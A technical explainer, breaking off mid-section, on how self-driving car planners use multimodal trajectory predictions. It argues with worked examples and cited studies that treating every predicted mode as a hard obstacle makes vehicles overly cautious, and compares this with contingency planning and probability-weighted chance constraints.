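# Why planning around every predicted trajectory makes self-driving cars overly cautious

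## How a driving system predicts other vehicles and plans around them

Motion planning software chooses where a self-driving car will go over the next few seconds. Other drivers make this hard because sensors can measure where their cars are but not what they intend. For example, the self-driving car, which engineers call the ego vehicle, may be heading straight through a junction without traffic lights when an oncoming car slows near the middle. The oncoming driver may wait or turn left across the ego vehicle's path. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both use a similar scene to explain how a car can plan when more than one future is possible.

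Prediction software normally supplies both futures, each with a probability. One simple rule is to treat every predicted trajectory as an obstacle the car must plan to avoid. Critics hold that this makes the car overly cautious. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, warn that many low-probability forecasts can trigger abrupt braking in otherwise normal situations. Judging this criticism requires knowing where the forecasts come from and how the planner uses them.

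### One cycle from sensors to steering

*Pixel State Value Network for Combined Prediction and Planning in Interactive Environments* (2023) describes the usual driving system as a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control. At the junction, perception software finds the oncoming car in raw lidar, radar and camera measurements and tracks it over time. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Uber whose tracker reports each vehicle's bounding box, position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of turn, for example every tenth of a second.

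The predictor uses these reports and a detailed map of lanes and crosswalks to predict possible future paths for the oncoming car. The planner then picks a path and a speed profile for the ego vehicle, and the controller turns the beginning of that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. After the ego vehicle moves a little, the cycle repeats with new measurements.

This modular design is one of several. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, survey systems that make a new forecast for each candidate ego plan, systems that train the predictor and planner together, and end-to-end systems in which one network maps sensor data to driving commands. One reason for these designs is that other drivers respond to what the ego vehicle does, and a predictor that runs before the planner can easily miss this. *Perfect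 Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) notes that decoupling the two modules can lead to suboptimal behaviour. The modular design is easier to analyse, however, because the predictor passes its predictions to the planner as an explicit list.

### What a multimodal predictor outputs

A multimodal predictor outputs several possible trajectories, called modes, for each vehicle. It usually assigns each mode a probability, and the probabilities for one vehicle sum to 1. For example, it might give the oncoming car a 0.8 probability of waiting and a 0.2 probability of turning left. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic with a task of forecasting motion over the next eight seconds. According to *MotionLM* (2023), a model receives one second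 of past motion and must return six trajectories for each target vehicle, with a likelihood for each.

A bare trajectory is too exact, since a driver who turns may do so faster or slower, tighter or wider. Many predictors therefore put a cloud of uncertainty around each one. The result is a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, which Wu and colleagues call a de facto standard in the field. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019) used in *MultiPath*, it reads:

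$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\big(s_t;\ \mu_{k,t}(x),\ \Sigma_{k,t}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is everything the car has observed, $s$ is one possible future trajectory with positions $s_1$ to $s_T$, and $\pi_k$ is the probability of mode $k$. The symbol $\mathcal{N}$ is a two-dimensional bell curve. Its centre $\mu_{k,t}$ is the vehicle's expected position at time $t$ under mode $k$, and $\Sigma_{k,t}$ gives the size and shape of the uncertainty around that position. The formula calculates how likely a trajectory is by measuring how well it fits each mode at every time step, multiplying that fit by the mode's probability, and adding the results across modes.

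Chai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in this formula. The weights $\pi_k$ represent intent uncertainty, which concerns what the driver means to do, such as wait or turn. The bell curves represent control uncertainty, which concerns how the driver will carry it out. The weights do not change with $t$ because each mode is a whole future trajectory.

Averaging the modes into a single best guess produces a trajectory that matches neither of them. With weights of 0.8 for waiting and 0.2 for turning, the averaged oncoming car creeps a fifth of the way towards the positions of a turning car, which no driver does when either waiting or turning. Models that output only one trajectory tend to produce such averages. Cui and colleagues show a vehicle approaching an intersection where it could go straight or turn right, and their single-trajectory model predicts roughly the mean of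 the two. Their two-mode model at first assigns the right turn a slightly higher probability, but three time steps later, with the vehicle still going straight, that probability has dropped sharply.

Chai and colleagues found the same in a simulated three-way intersection, where vehicles took the left, middle and right paths with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A single-trajectory model predicted the mean of the three paths, with an uncertainty that grew as the paths diverged. A model with three modes recovered each path and its probability.

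### Why unlikely futures are in the list

A recording of traffic shows only what happened. If a driver waited at a junction, the data do not include the turn the driver could have made instead. A prediction model must therefore be trained to produce several possible trajectories from examples that each show only one.

A model that predicts several trajectories, or modes, can be trained to minimise its average error over all of them, weighted by their probabilities. Cui and colleagues found that this caused mode collapse, in which trajectories meant to differ come out nearly identical. With three modes, the error six seconds ahead was 4.13 metres, compared with 4.14 metres for a model that predicts a single trajectory.

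The standard remedy is winner-take-all training. For each recording, the model outputs its $M$ trajectories, and the training software finds the one, $m^*$, that lies closest to what the vehicle really did. The penalty is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{m^*} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \lVert \tau_h - \tilde{\tau}_{m^*,h} \rVert$$

where $\tau_h$ is the recorded position at step $h$, $\tilde{\tau}_{m^*,h}$ is the winner's predicted position, $H$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the winner's probability towards 1 and the others towards 0. The second pulls the winner's trajectory towards the recorded one and leaves the losing trajectories where they were. Under this rule the three-mode error at six seconds fell to 2.31 metres. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since Cui and colleagues counted the best trajectory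 among those with a probability of at least 0.2, which gives a model with several modes more than one try.

This rule preserves the full path of a rare manoeuvre, even though the manoeuvre ends up with a low probability. Suppose that one recorded driver in twenty turns left at such a junction and the other nineteen wait. Once one mode has come to represent turning, only the recordings it wins affect its trajectory, so the drivers who waited do not pull the predicted left turn back towards the stop line. Wu and colleagues show that winner-take-all training behaves much like K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around their means, in that the best trajectory for a mode is the mean of the recordings it wins. When there are more modes than real manoeuvres, the same process splits one common manoeuvre into several near-copies.

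Designers also build in variety directly. *Wayformer* (2022) and several other predictors train on the closest mode in this way. According to Wu and colleagues, such models typically start with 64 modes to cover more possible futures, then select or merge them down to five or six. Chai and colleagues started with a fixed set of template trajectories, normally obtained by clustering recorded ones. On some datasets, common driving dominated so heavily that clustering returned many versions of the same few manoeuvres, so they instead spread the templates evenly over the space of trajectories, which gives rare movements as much room as common ones.

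Public benchmarks reward the same thing. Their most common measure is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - \hat{s}^{\,k}_t \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the true position at time $t$, and $\hat{s}^{\,k}_t$ is the position at that time in predicted trajectory $k$. The measure is the average distance between each predicted trajectory and the true one, keeping only the smallest average. If five out of six trajectories are far off and the sixth is off by half a metre on average, the score is half a metre. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, is the smallest distance between a predicted final position and the true one. The miss rate is the share of cases in which no trajectory comes close enough to the truth. The Waymo benchmark sets separate sideways and lengthwise limits for this, which are stricter for slow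 vehicles and for the near future.

Keeping only the best trajectory makes sense because, as Chai and colleagues point out, a model should not be penalised for a reasonable prediction merely because the driver did something else. The drawback is that extra guesses are not penalised either. When Ettinger and colleagues let a baseline model make more predictions, minADE kept improving, however little confidence the model assigned to the best one. They added another measure, mean average precision (mAP), which penalises wrong trajectories to which the model assigns high confidence. The baseline's mAP was highest with three predictions for three- and five-second forecasts, and with six for eight-second forecasts. Even so, Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues (2021) observe in *MultiPath++* that both miss rate and mAP require a model to represent diverse outcomes with few trajectories.

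Safety is another reason to predict several trajectories, because the planner gets no warning if the predictor leaves out what the driver ends up doing. For this reason, Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) list coverage of the likely outcomes among the main requirements for a predictor in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*. A predictor that includes an unlikely left turn in its output is therefore not malfunctioning. The planner can tell that the turn is unlikely only from its low probability, and Wu and colleagues find that these probabilities are often uninformative.

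### The planner as an optimiser

The planner's side of the problem has a compact general form, which Mustafa and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\tau} J(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\tau) \le b_j, \quad j = 1, \dots, n$$

The variable $\tau$ is a trajectory for the ego vehicle. The cost $J$ is a weighted sum of quantities the designers want to keep small. Mustafa and colleagues include distance from the lane's reference path, departure from the desired speed, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which makes passengers uncomfortable). They also include a term for progress along the road.

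The conditions $g_j(\tau) \le b_j$ are hard constraints. The planner can trade one cost against another, for example by accepting a little discomfort for better progress, but it cannot violate a constraint to save time. Some constraints express the car's physical limits, such as how fast it can accelerate and how tightly it can turn. Others keep it away from obstacles, typically by requiring a minimum distance between the ego vehicle and another vehicle's predicted position at every time step.

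The trajectories that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set. If this set is empty, the planner needs a fallback. In that case, the planner that Mustafa and colleagues built chooses the least risky trajectory that the car can physically follow.

Planners differ in how they search for the best trajectory. Mustafa and colleagues generate many candidates, discard those that break a constraint, and choose the remaining one that scores best. Another common method is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of how the car responds to steering and acceleration. At each step, MPC computes a sequence of control inputs over the planning horizon, applies only the first, and then solves the problem again. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses the kinematic bicycle model, which reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel. *LA-RL* (2025) uses a version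 of MPC that constrains the distance to obstacles at each step of the horizon.

Because the car replans constantly, it will replace the later part of any plan several times before reaching it. That part still affects what the car does now, because the plan has to satisfy the constraints over the whole planning horizon. If every trajectory that keeps up speed now would run into an obstacle four seconds ahead, the car has to start slowing down now, even if the obstacle is only a prediction that may be gone in the next planning cycle.

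### Three ways to use the modes

A distance constraint requires one position for the other vehicle at each moment, but a multimodal predictor gives several. Planners handle this in three main ways.

Most-likely-mode planning uses the mode with the highest probability and ignores the rest. If an oncoming car has a 0.8 probability of waiting and a 0.2 probability of turning, the ego vehicle plans as if the car will wait. If turning becomes the more probable mode in a later cycle, the planner switches to it.

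Per-mode obstacle treatment requires one ego plan to avoid every mode over the whole horizon. If $x_t$ is the ego vehicle's position at step $t$, $o^k_t$ the other vehicle's position under mode $k$, and $r$ the safety distance, the condition is

$$\lVert x_t - o^k_t \rVert \ge r \quad \text{for every mode } k \text{ and every step } t$$

The rule does not use the mode probability $\pi_k$, so a mode with probability 0.01 restricts the plan as much as the same mode with probability 0.9. Mustafa and colleagues include a planner of this type, which they call the "robust baseline", among their comparison methods. The same rule applies to multiple vehicles, so three vehicles with six modes each give eighteen trajectories to avoid.

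Contingency planning computes one shared first stretch and then a separate continuation for each mode. The moment at which the shared stretch ends is the branching time, $t_b$. Mustafa and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\tau}\ J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\text{conting}}(\tau_{t_b:T}, \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ runs over the modes and $p(\lambda)$ is the probability of each. The shared stretch must be safe whichever mode comes true, while each continuation has to be safe only for its own. In the junction scene as Zheng and colleagues draw it, the ego vehicle follows the shared stretch towards the intersection, then drives through if the other car yields and stops if it turns. The method assumes that by the branching time the car will be able to tell which of the two is happening. More traffic makes the plan grow quickly, because each combination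 of modes may need its own continuation, and three vehicles with six modes each have 216 combinations. Branch MPC is the form of contingency planning that optimises the shared stretch and its continuations together, carries out the first step, and then replans.

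## How an obstacle for every prediction can leave no way forward

Treating each predicted mode as an obstacle is simpler than contingency planning because the planner searches for only one trajectory. The difficulty is that this trajectory must satisfy the constraints from every mode at once.

### One plan for every mode

Suppose vehicle $i$ has $K_i$ modes, and let $F_{i,k}$ be the set of ego trajectories that keep the safety distance from its mode $k$ at every step. A plan that avoids every mode of every vehicle has to lie in all of these sets at once. If $F_0$ contains the trajectories that respect the road and the car's physical limits, the feasible set is

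$$F = F_0 \cap \bigcap_{i} \bigcap_{k=1}^{K_i} F_{i,k}$$

Adding another set to an intersection never enlarges it, so a new mode can only remove trajectories from $F$ or leave it unchanged. The cost of the best remaining plan can therefore only rise or stay the same.

Manas and Paschke (2026) use almost exactly this rule in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*. Their planner plans three seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. At each step, it keeps the ego vehicle at least 4.3 metres from the predicted centre of every other vehicle under every mode. That distance consists of 1.5 metres of clearance, 2.5 metres for the other vehicle's radius and a 0.3-metre buffer. The optimisation does not use any probabilities the predictor may supply.

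Batkovic, Rosolia and colleagues give an equivalent rule in *A Robust Scenario MPC Approach for Uncertain Multi-modal Obstacles*. For each moment, they merge the positions possible under any mode into one forbidden region. They then require a single sequence of control inputs to stay out of that region, which is the same as staying in the intersection above. They call this approach "simple, yet often conservative" and compare their own planner against it. Zheng and colleagues describe a forerunner in early min-max control, where a controller fixed one sequence of actions in advance to withstand every possible disturbance. This typically led to excessive caution and to problems with no solution.

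*Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Predictions using Model Predictive Control* (Nair, Tseng and Borrelli, 2022) gives an example with learned predictions. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a self-driving car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. A version of MultiPath predicts three modes for the oncoming car, and the planner looks for a single plan that satisfies the collision constraints for all three. The plan is somewhat more flexible than a fixed trajectory because it includes corrections that depend on how far the oncoming car strays from its predicted path. Nair and colleagues added these corrections because a fixed sequence of inputs has to satisfy every constraint however the other car moves, which can make it conservative.

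The rule requires the ego vehicle's plan to avoid every predicted trajectory of another vehicle, even though at most one of them can happen. An oncoming driver who turns now cannot also turn two seconds later, but the plan has to avoid the oncoming car's predicted positions in both cases. The rule is attractive because any plan that satisfies it is safe whichever prediction comes true. But the ego vehicle could also stay safe by responding differently to each future, provided it learned in time which one was happening. The rule instead requires a single response that suits them all. In the junction scene that Mustafa and colleagues draw, the only response that is safe whether the other driver yields or turns is to brake.

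Predictions for different vehicles do not exclude one another in this way. Two drivers can both turn, so a plan that allows for both turns accounts for something that could happen.

### A crossing worked through

An example shows how much a few unlikely modes can matter. A 5-metre-long ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, and its front bumper is 20 metres from a conflict zone, the 5-metre stretch of road that an oncoming car would cross if it turned left. At constant speed, the ego vehicle enters the zone after 2.0 seconds, and its rear bumper leaves after 3.0 seconds, when the vehicle has travelled 30 metres.

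The predictor gives three modes for the oncoming car. The car yields with probability 0.90. It turns fast with probability 0.06, occupying the zone from 1.8 to 3.4 seconds. It turns slowly with probability 0.04, occupying the zone from 3.2 to 6.0 seconds. For simplicity, we assume the ego vehicle may enter the zone as soon as the other car leaves it.

If each predicted mode is treated as an obstacle, the two turns together block the zone from 1.8 to 6.0 seconds. The ego vehicle cannot get through first. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers $10 \times 1.8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 1.8^2 = 21.2$ metres by 1.8 seconds, but it needs to cover 30 to clear the zone. That would take an acceleration of 7.4 m/s², far beyond normal driving. It therefore has to stay out until 6.0 seconds. The gentlest way is to brake at $10^2 / (2 \times 20) = 2.5$ m/s², stop at the edge of the zone after four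 seconds and wait two more. If it braked harder at the start, it could creep forward instead of stopping, but it could not enter any sooner.

The planner thus orders a stop because of two futures with a joint probability of 0.10. Removing either turn changes the result.

| Modes the plan must avoid | Zone blocked | A plan that works |
|---|---|---|
| Yield only | Never | Keep going at 10 m/s |
| Yield and slow turn | 3.2 to 6.0 s | Keep going at 10 m/s and leave the zone at 3.0 s |
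| Yield and fast turn | 1.8 to 3.4 s | Slow to about 4 m/s and enter the zone at 3.4 s |
| Yield and both turns | 1.8 to 6.0 s | Brake to a stop and wait until 6.0 s |

Without the fast turn, the ego vehicle does not have to brake, because it leaves the zone 0.2 seconds before the slow turn begins. Without the slow turn, it can brake at 3 m/s² for just under two seconds and then roll into the zone at 4.3 m/s. The braking is no gentler than before, but the car keeps moving and crosses much sooner.

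A driver who knew which of the three futures was coming would not have to stop in any of them. Keeping speed is safe if the other car yields or turns slowly, and slowing down to enter at 3.4 seconds is safe if it yields or turns fast. Neither option is safe in all three futures, so a planner that must avoid every predicted trajectory has to stop and wait.

### When the feasible set is empty

In this example the ego vehicle still had room to stop. Suppose instead that the predictor doesn't list the turns until the ego vehicle is 8 metres from the zone, still travelling at 10 m/s, and that together the turns block the zone from 0.7 to 5.0 seconds. Stopping within 8 metres takes $10^2 / (2 \times 8) = 6.25$ m/s², which exceeds the car's limit of 6 m/s². Getting through first would mean covering 18 metres in 0.7 seconds, but the car covers only 7 metres in that time at its current speed. No trajectory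 satisfies every constraint, which means the feasible set is empty.

Braking at the limit of 6 m/s² stops the car in 8.33 metres, with its front bumper only 33 centimetres inside the zone. If the turns had appeared a thirtieth of a second earlier, a valid plan would have existed. But the constraint rules out this trajectory just as it rules out one that drives straight through the other car, however improbable the turns are.

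Control engineers call a planner recursively feasible if having a valid plan now guarantees a valid plan at the next step. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for one planner under two main conditions. The number of modes must not rise from one step to the next, and a predicted position must not shift by more than the shrinking uncertainty around it allows. For their own planner, Batkovic and colleagues similarly need each new set of possible positions to lie inside one of the previous sets. They also assume that the car can always reach a state in which it will remain safe.

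Turns that appear late break these conditions, and learned predictors do not reliably meet them. When Ren and colleagues tested their planners with Trajectron++, a learned predictor, its forecasts for turning cars shifted substantially between steps, and the spread around them grew or shrank irregularly. The guarantee therefore did not apply, and in some runs the planner started with a valid plan but later could not find one.

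### Why some scenes are worse than others

Where the modes lie matters more than how many there are. A mode that nearly copies another rules out few additional trajectories, and one that the ego vehicle cannot reach within the horizon rules out none. Manas and Paschke therefore calculate how far the ego vehicle could travel by each step and drop every constraint beyond that range, which leaves the feasible set unchanged. In the scenarios for which they give figures, the share of distance constraints that remained ranged from 17% on a highway merge to 72% at a dense intersection. Extra modes do the most harm in tight, busy places, where more of them lie within reach and one more can close the last gap between two others.

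Uncertainty within a mode has a similar effect, because a planner that allows for it must keep a wider margin around the predicted path. In the crossing example, suppose the timing of the slow turn is uncertain by 0.8 seconds either way, so that it may block the zone from 2.4 to 6.8 seconds. Even at an acceleration of 2 m/s², the ego vehicle covers only 29.8 of the 30 metres it needs by 2.4 seconds. The slow turn required no braking before, but now it forces a stop even without the fast turn.

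The required margin depends on the assumptions made about prediction errors. In the left turn, Nair and colleagues limit the risk of violating each constraint to 5%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the margin must be 1.64 standard deviations. If only their mean and variance are known, it must be 4.36, so the same forecast produces a much larger obstacle.

Larger margins do not always slow the car, however. In one of their simulations, the ego vehicle could only speed up or slow down on a straight path through an intersection with two other vehicles. A planner that guarded against the full range of errors took 9.15 seconds on average to get through, compared with 8.59 seconds for one that used a margin of two standard deviations. The more cautious planner also broke the constraints less often, in 1.07% of time steps compared with 3.88%. But in the left turn with a single predicted mode,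 the ego vehicle could also steer. With the wider margin, it swung further from its reference path, kept up its speed and finished in 10.32 seconds instead of 11.17. These figures come from only ten runs per planner, but they fit the geometry, since enlarging an obstacle need not stop a car that has room to go round it.

A longer planning horizon adds steps at which the constraints apply, and the later steps are the most restrictive because predictions spread out over time. Ren and colleagues report that when Trajectron++ forecast a vehicle's position four seconds ahead at a real intersection, the forecast varied by up to 28 metres. Treating that whole range as an obstacle can block the entire junction. In their simulated intersections, a planner that computed the whole path to the goal once, without replanning, never found a valid plan. Planners that computed a shorter stretch and replanned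 with new observations usually did.

Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem. With a three-second horizon, the planner in the crossing example would at first miss the slow turn, which starts to block the zone at 3.2 seconds. The turn would come within the horizon 0.2 seconds later, when the car has slightly less road left for braking. If the horizon is too short, the car may have to stop late and hard instead of early and gently, or the planner may have no feasible trajectory left.

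More vehicles add more constraints, and the same simulations give some idea of the effect. Ren and colleagues ran 100 trials at a T-junction with one other car and 100 at a star-shaped junction with two. Trajectron++ started with two modes for the single car and three for each of the two cars. One planner sought a single trajectory that avoided every mode. It allowed the same risk for each mode, so a mode's probability didn't affect its margin. This planner reached the goal without running out of valid plans in 93% of trials at the T-junction and 92% at the star-shaped junction. A second planner used wider margins, intended to guarantee recursive feasibility. It succeeded in 85% of trials at the T-junction and none at the star-shaped junction.

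The comparison shows that avoiding every mode can work with two cars when the margins are moderate. Wide margins and several vehicles together left no way forward. The two junctions differed in layout as well as in the number of cars, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of traffic.

### Adding modes and multiplying them

When a planner treats each predicted mode of each vehicle as a separate obstacle, the number of constraints grows with the sum of the modes, and the planner still computes only one ego trajectory. A contingency planner may have to account for every combination of modes across vehicles, and the number of combinations grows with the product. Manas and Paschke present the smaller count as a main advantage of their method.

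A single plan that avoids every mode of the first vehicle and every mode of the second also avoids every pairing of the two, so considering each vehicle's modes separately is enough to guarantee safety. The combinations matter when the ego vehicle may respond differently to each, as in contingency planning. Mustafa and colleagues therefore form all combinations and calculate a probability for each. Some of the planning trees that Zheng and colleagues describe stop branching after a few steps to keep the number of combinations manageable.

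Handling each vehicle separately gives the planner fewer cases to count, but it also makes the planner more cautious. Some combinations of predictions cannot happen, such as two cars driving through the same narrow gap at the same moment. The planner still has to avoid both cars in that gap, because it cannot represent that one car's presence rules out the other's.

One compromise is to group the predictions. *Clustering obstacle predictions to improve contingency planning for autonomous road vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2011) sorts mutually exclusive predictions into clusters so that the planner needs fewer contingency paths. The algorithm is designed to make the clusters differ as much as possible in their likely effect on the robot's path. In simulation, the planner kept many of the benefits of a separate path for every prediction. *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions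 for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) used clustering to extend a contingency planner to several obstacles. In simulation, this planner drove more assertively than one with a single path, without reducing overall safety.

The two approaches are the extremes of clustering. With a single cluster, one path has to work for every prediction, as when each mode is treated as an obstacle. With one cluster per prediction, the planner makes a full set of contingency plans. Between these extremes, the result depends on which predictions are grouped together. In the crossing example, a path that works for both turns has to stop, even though the turns share an intention. Grouping the slow turn with yielding works better, because the ego vehicle can keep its speed in both cases. The fast turn then gets its own path, on which the car slows down but keeps rolling. It therefore makes sense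 to compare predictions by how the ego vehicle has to respond to them.

Ren and colleagues use a simpler grouping in their contingency planner. When one car has three modes and another has two, they plan three trajectories instead of six. The first handles each car's first mode, the second handles each car's second mode, and the third handles the remaining mode. This covers every mode but leaves out most of the possible pairings. The shared stretch lasts one step.

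### What the car does without a valid plan

A planner that finds no valid trajectory still has to send the car a command. The simplest fallback is to brake hard, which takes little computation and needs no prediction. When the planner of Nair and colleagues has no solution, the car brakes at 6 m/s², twice the limit for ordinary planning in their left-turn simulation. In that simulation, the planner with the narrower margin had no solution in 2.7% of time steps, even with only one predicted mode. Hard braking may be out of proportion to the threat, and in the example of the empty feasible set, it also leaves the front of the car in the conflict zone.

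*Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) describes another option, in which every plan includes a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the planner does not choose a new trajectory in the next cycle, the robot carries out the manoeuvre from its previous plan. The method avoided at-fault collisions in thousands of simulations and in several demonstrations on a Segway and a small electric vehicle. Such guarantees depend on assumptions about other road users, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself cause a collision if other drivers break the rules the planner assumes.

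Mustafa and colleagues' least-risk fallback ranks trajectories by the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity, which depends on the vehicles' masses, speeds and angle of impact. Unlike treating every mode as an obstacle, this ranking accounts for how likely each mode is. A trajectory that slightly enters the path of an unlikely turn can therefore rank above an emergency stop that creates a larger risk elsewhere.

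A planner can also relax its requirements in stages, as Manas and Paschke's does. It first drops preferences, such as a comfortable clearance of six metres, and tries again with every hard constraint in place. If that fails too, it applies an emergency command from a fixed set of acceleration and steering options.

A version that treated the distance to other vehicles purely as a preference never had to abandon a run, but it collided in 3.0% of 300 simulated runs, and in 18% of the runs with a difficult left turn. The versions with hard distance constraints had no collisions in the same scenarios. Relaxing the constraints can thus remove the problem of the empty set but bring back the risk of collisions.

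Some planners avoid the problem by not starting a manoeuvre. Ren and colleagues require a valid plan for the whole interaction before the ego vehicle begins it. If several cars in the next lane make a lane change impossible, the ego vehicle stays in its own lane. The equivalent at a junction is to wait at the entrance. For severe faults or conflicts it cannot resolve, a supervising system may abandon the trip and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop on the hard shoulder.

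### How waiting can prolong itself

Most of these responses slow or stop the car, and a stopped car has more difficulty finding a long enough gap in the next cycle. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle in the crossing example passes through the 10-metre conflict zone in one second. From a standstill at the edge of the zone, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², it takes $\sqrt{2 \times 10 / 2} \approx 3.2$ seconds, so it needs a gap more than three times as long.

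Suppose the oncoming driver is waiting too, and the predictor still forecasts both possible turns. These turns might block the zone from 0.8 to 5.0 seconds from now. The ego vehicle cannot clear it in 0.8 seconds, so the best valid plan is to wait five seconds and then cross. The car carries out only the first step of this plan, which is to wait. A tenth of a second later, the other driver has not moved, the predictor returns much the same forecast, and the new plan again puts the crossing five seconds away. As this repeats, the car never crosses, even though every plan includes a crossing and each decision to wait is valid under the rule.

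The wait ends if the predictor drops the turns. Ren and colleagues observed that a vehicle's modes generally reduce to one as evidence about its movement accumulates. In their T-junction simulations, the planner with wide margins stopped completely until the other car had left, while the planner with moderate margins only slowed down. Successful trials averaged 8.32 seconds with the first planner and 6.88 with the second, so the delay was short. At a busier junction, the next oncoming car may add a new pair of predicted turns before the last pair has gone. The ego vehicle then has to wait for a 3.2-second period in which no predicted path crosses the zone, even if none of the drivers ever turns.

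## What is lost when the planner ignores probabilities

In the crossing example, the ego vehicle stops for two turns with a joint probability of 0.10, and it would also stop if that probability were 0.001. A planner that uses probabilities can limit the chance of a collision, instead of ruling out every predicted one, by applying a chance constraint. When predictions come as separate modes, there are two ways to write this constraint, and only one uses the mode probabilities.

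### Total risk and risk within each mode

Let $r_k(\tau)$ be the probability of a collision if the ego vehicle follows trajectory $\tau$ and the other vehicle follows mode $k$. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the other vehicle may stray from its predicted path. Since the other vehicle follows only one mode, the total risk is the average of these risks, weighted by the mode probabilities:

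$$R(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, r_k(\tau)$$

*Probabilistically Safe Motion Planning to Avoid Dynamic Obstacles with Uncertain Motion Patterns* (Aoude, Luders and colleagues, 2013) presents a planner based on this sum. The planner treats each possible behaviour of another vehicle as a separate obstacle, multiplies the risk from that obstacle by the probability of the behaviour, and adds the results over all behaviours and vehicles.

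A designer can require the total risk to stay below a limit $\varepsilon$, which we can call the weighted limit:

$$\sum_{k} \pi_k \, r_k(\tau) \le \varepsilon$$

Or the designer can require the risk to stay below $\varepsilon$ within every mode, which is the per-mode limit:

$$r_k(\tau) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every mode } k$$

A plan that meets the per-mode limit also meets the weighted one, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. But a plan can meet the weighted limit and still break the per-mode one. Suppose an oncoming car yields with probability 0.99 and turns with probability 0.01, and a plan is safe if the car yields but has a 50% chance of a collision if it turns. The total risk is 0.5%, which is within a weighted limit of 1%, but the 50% risk if the car turns is fifty times a per-mode limit of 1%.

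The per-mode limit does not contain $\pi_k$, so it allows exactly the same trajectories whether the turn has a probability of 0.5 or 0.001. Under the weighted limit, a plan that is safe in all other modes may carry a risk of up to $\varepsilon / \pi_k$ in mode $k$. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, this risk translates into a margin around the predicted path, measured in standard deviations. For a limit of 1%, the margins are:

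| Probability of the turn | Highest risk within the turn under the weighted limit | Margin under the weighted limit | Margin under the per-mode limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 2.05 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | No limit | None | 2.33 |

Ignoring probabilities adds little unnecessary caution when the modes are about equally likely. The excess caution grows as a mode becomes less probable, and once the mode's probability falls below $\varepsilon$, the weighted limit can leave it unconstrained. Per-mode obstacle treatment ignores probabilities just as the per-mode limit does, but it fixes a distance instead of a risk.

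### Dividing a risk budget

Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, write the weighted limit as a budget. Each mode gets its own limit $\varepsilon_k$, and the limits must satisfy

$$r_k(\tau) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{k} \pi_k \, \varepsilon_k = \varepsilon$$

Setting every $\varepsilon_k$ equal to $\varepsilon$ gives the per-mode limit. An unequal division lets the planner accept more risk in the modes that obstruct it most. In the crossing example, with a budget of 5%, the planner could ignore the slow turn, which uses 4 percentage points. The remaining point would allow a risk of about 17% within the fast turn, provided the plan is safe if the other car yields.

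In practice the gain can be small. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour used the predictor Trajectron++ on two intersection scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded traffic. In their main tests they divided the budget equally among modes. They then searched for the best division, but the search was too slow to use on the road and barely improved the plans. Where the equal division allowed no valid plan, the search didn't find one either.

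A likely reason is that the budget was already tiny. Spreading the initial 5% over eight time steps and two other vehicles left 0.31% for each vehicle at each step. The planner could therefore ignore a mode only if its probability was below 0.31%. For a mode with a 10% probability, it could only reduce the margin from 2.7 to 1.9 standard deviations.

Keeping the modes separate made a much bigger difference in these scenes. With all the modes merged into a single bell curve, none of the planners found a valid plan in either scene. With separate modes, every planner found one in both scenes, even though the limits ignored the mode probabilities.

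### Scaling the margin by probability

A more direct approach is to give more likely modes larger safety regions. *Non-Conservative Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles by Estimating Intentions of Dynamic Obstacles* (Benciolini, Wollherr and Leibold, 2023) does this without computing a total risk. In the simplest version of its rule, a mode with a probability of 0.8 gets a region meant to contain 80% of the positions possible under that mode. As the probability approaches zero, the region shrinks to a point.

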